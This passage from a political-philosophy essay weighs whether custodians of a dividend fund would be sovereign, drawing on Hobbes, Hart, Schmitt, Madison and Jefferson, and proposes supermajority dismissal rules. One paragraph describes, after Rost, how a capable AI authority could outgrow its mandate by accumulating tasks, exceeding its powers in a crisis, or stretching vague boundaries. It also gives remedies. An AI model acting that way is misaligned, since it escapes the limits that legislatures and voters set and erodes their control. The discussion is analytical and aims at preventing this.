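| A court rejects the panel's reading | The bank follows the court | The panel can treat the ruling as obstruction |
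| Voters dismiss the panel | The bank stops accepting its signatures | The panel can punish the officials who carry out the result |

The second panel is sovereign, or close to it, by almost any of the tests above. If the government collects $250 billion a year, seizing $25 billion forces it to cut a tenth of its spending or raise taxes, and the custodians will have made that choice for it. To collect the money and punish officials, the panel needs tax collectors and police who obey it over parliament. The mandate still gives the court the last word and lets voters dismiss the custodians. But the designers let the panel punish officials to protect the payment, and it can use that power against the people who would have to enforce both limits. If the police split their loyalty between the panel and parliament, the result is the conflict that Hobbes feared.

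The first panel is not sovereign by Hobbes's account. He allowed a sovereign to transfer lesser powers, such as coining money or managing the estates of orphaned heirs, and remain sovereign. He also accepted representatives for "certain particular ends" within limits the sovereign set. Paying a fixed dividend from a fund the panel already holds looks like this kind of limited delegation, provided the people can change the terms. Parliament would still control taxes, the army, the police and every other part of the budget.

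The drawback is that parliament can get around the first panel by taxing the dividend. A 50 percent tax would leave residents no better off than Alaska's veto did. The constitution could forbid special taxes on the dividend and let courts strike them down, the kind of legal limit Hart described, but it could hardly forbid every increase in income tax. A panel could make the dividend completely safe only by taking away the government's ordinary powers, which would make the panel itself the government.

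The first design can also turn into the second by small steps. Rost describes three ways in which a capable AI authority could outgrow its mandate. Legislatures may see that it works well and give it more tasks, such as disability benefits and then tax refunds. In a crisis, the authority may exceed its powers, for instance by making emergency payments in a pandemic, and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries of its task may also be unclear, as when a ruling on residence becomes a ruling on immigration. Rost suggests a remedy for each: a constitution that makes it hard to add tasks, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent judge of the boundaries. Rost also thinks that several AI systems checking one another could remove the single point of failure. But that would not settle whether people are free under a power they cannot effectively contest, even when it treats them well.

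### Permanence against dismissal

A panel that the people can dismiss is vulnerable to a government that claims to act for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt argued that the governments of the French Revolution ruled by dictatorial methods while claiming only to exercise the people's own authority. A modern government might call a vote during a panic, declare that the people have spoken, and take the fund.

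Making the panel impossible to dismiss would prevent this, but it would give the custodians final authority over the dividend. In *Federalist* No. 51, Madison considered protecting minorities by creating "a will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary ruler. He called this a precarious security, because an independent power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. Hobbes gave a similar warning about the temporary protectors that assemblies sometimes appoint when in danger, whom he called *custodes libertatis*, or guardians of liberty. He claimed that assemblies lost their power to these protectors more often than child kings lost theirs to regents.

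A middle course would allow dismissal, but only slowly and by a very large majority. Suppose that ending the dividend takes a two-thirds vote in each of three referendums, held four years apart. If a passing panic or a dishonest campaign has a 20 percent chance of winning any one vote, its chance of winning all three is 0.8 percent. A lasting desire for change with a 90 percent chance of winning each vote would win all three 73 percent of the time. These figures assume the votes are independent. A government that controlled the news for eight years might sway all three, and its chance of success could be close to 20 percent.

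Dismissing the custodians could be quicker than ending the dividend, as long as the fund then goes to a new panel and never to the treasury. A government would gain much less from a dismissal if it could not reach the money. It might still hope to influence who the new custodians are, so the commission that chooses them should already be in office when the dismissal is voted on.

Under these rules the panel would not be sovereign. Hobbes would say the sovereign is the two-thirds majority that can change the terms, while Hart would point out that the voters are also following rules. But just over a third of voters could indefinitely preserve an arrangement that nearly two-thirds wanted to end.

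Later generations would have good reason to object. Sixty-two years after the founding vote, anyone who took part at 18 or older would be at least 80. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that laws should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some obligations benefit the people who inherit them and that constant renewal would make every right uncertain. Circumstances also change in ways founders cannot foresee, and a future society might need hospitals or sea walls more than cash payments. Hobbes tells how the Athenians made it a capital crime to propose renewing a war over the island of Salamis. Solon, who thought the war necessary, had to pretend to be mad to propose it. The mandate should at least allow people to propose changes without being punished.

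The complaint that one generation should not bind the next is weaker for a dividend fund than for a public debt, because later generations inherit an asset. A generation that spent the principal would also bind its successors, and more tightly, since they could not vote the money back. This supports making it harder to spend the principal than to change how the fund pays out its income. A single two-thirds vote might be enough to redirect part of the income to public services, while spending the principal would require all three votes.

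Later voters could still ask why their votes should count for less than the founders' did. If 51 percent of voters adopted the mandate and repealing it takes 67 percent, the founders set a standard they did not meet themselves. The mandate could avoid this by requiring a two-thirds vote in each of three referendums for its own adoption, with payments starting provisionally after the first. For the next eight years, however, the dividend would be protected only by a law that another vote could end.
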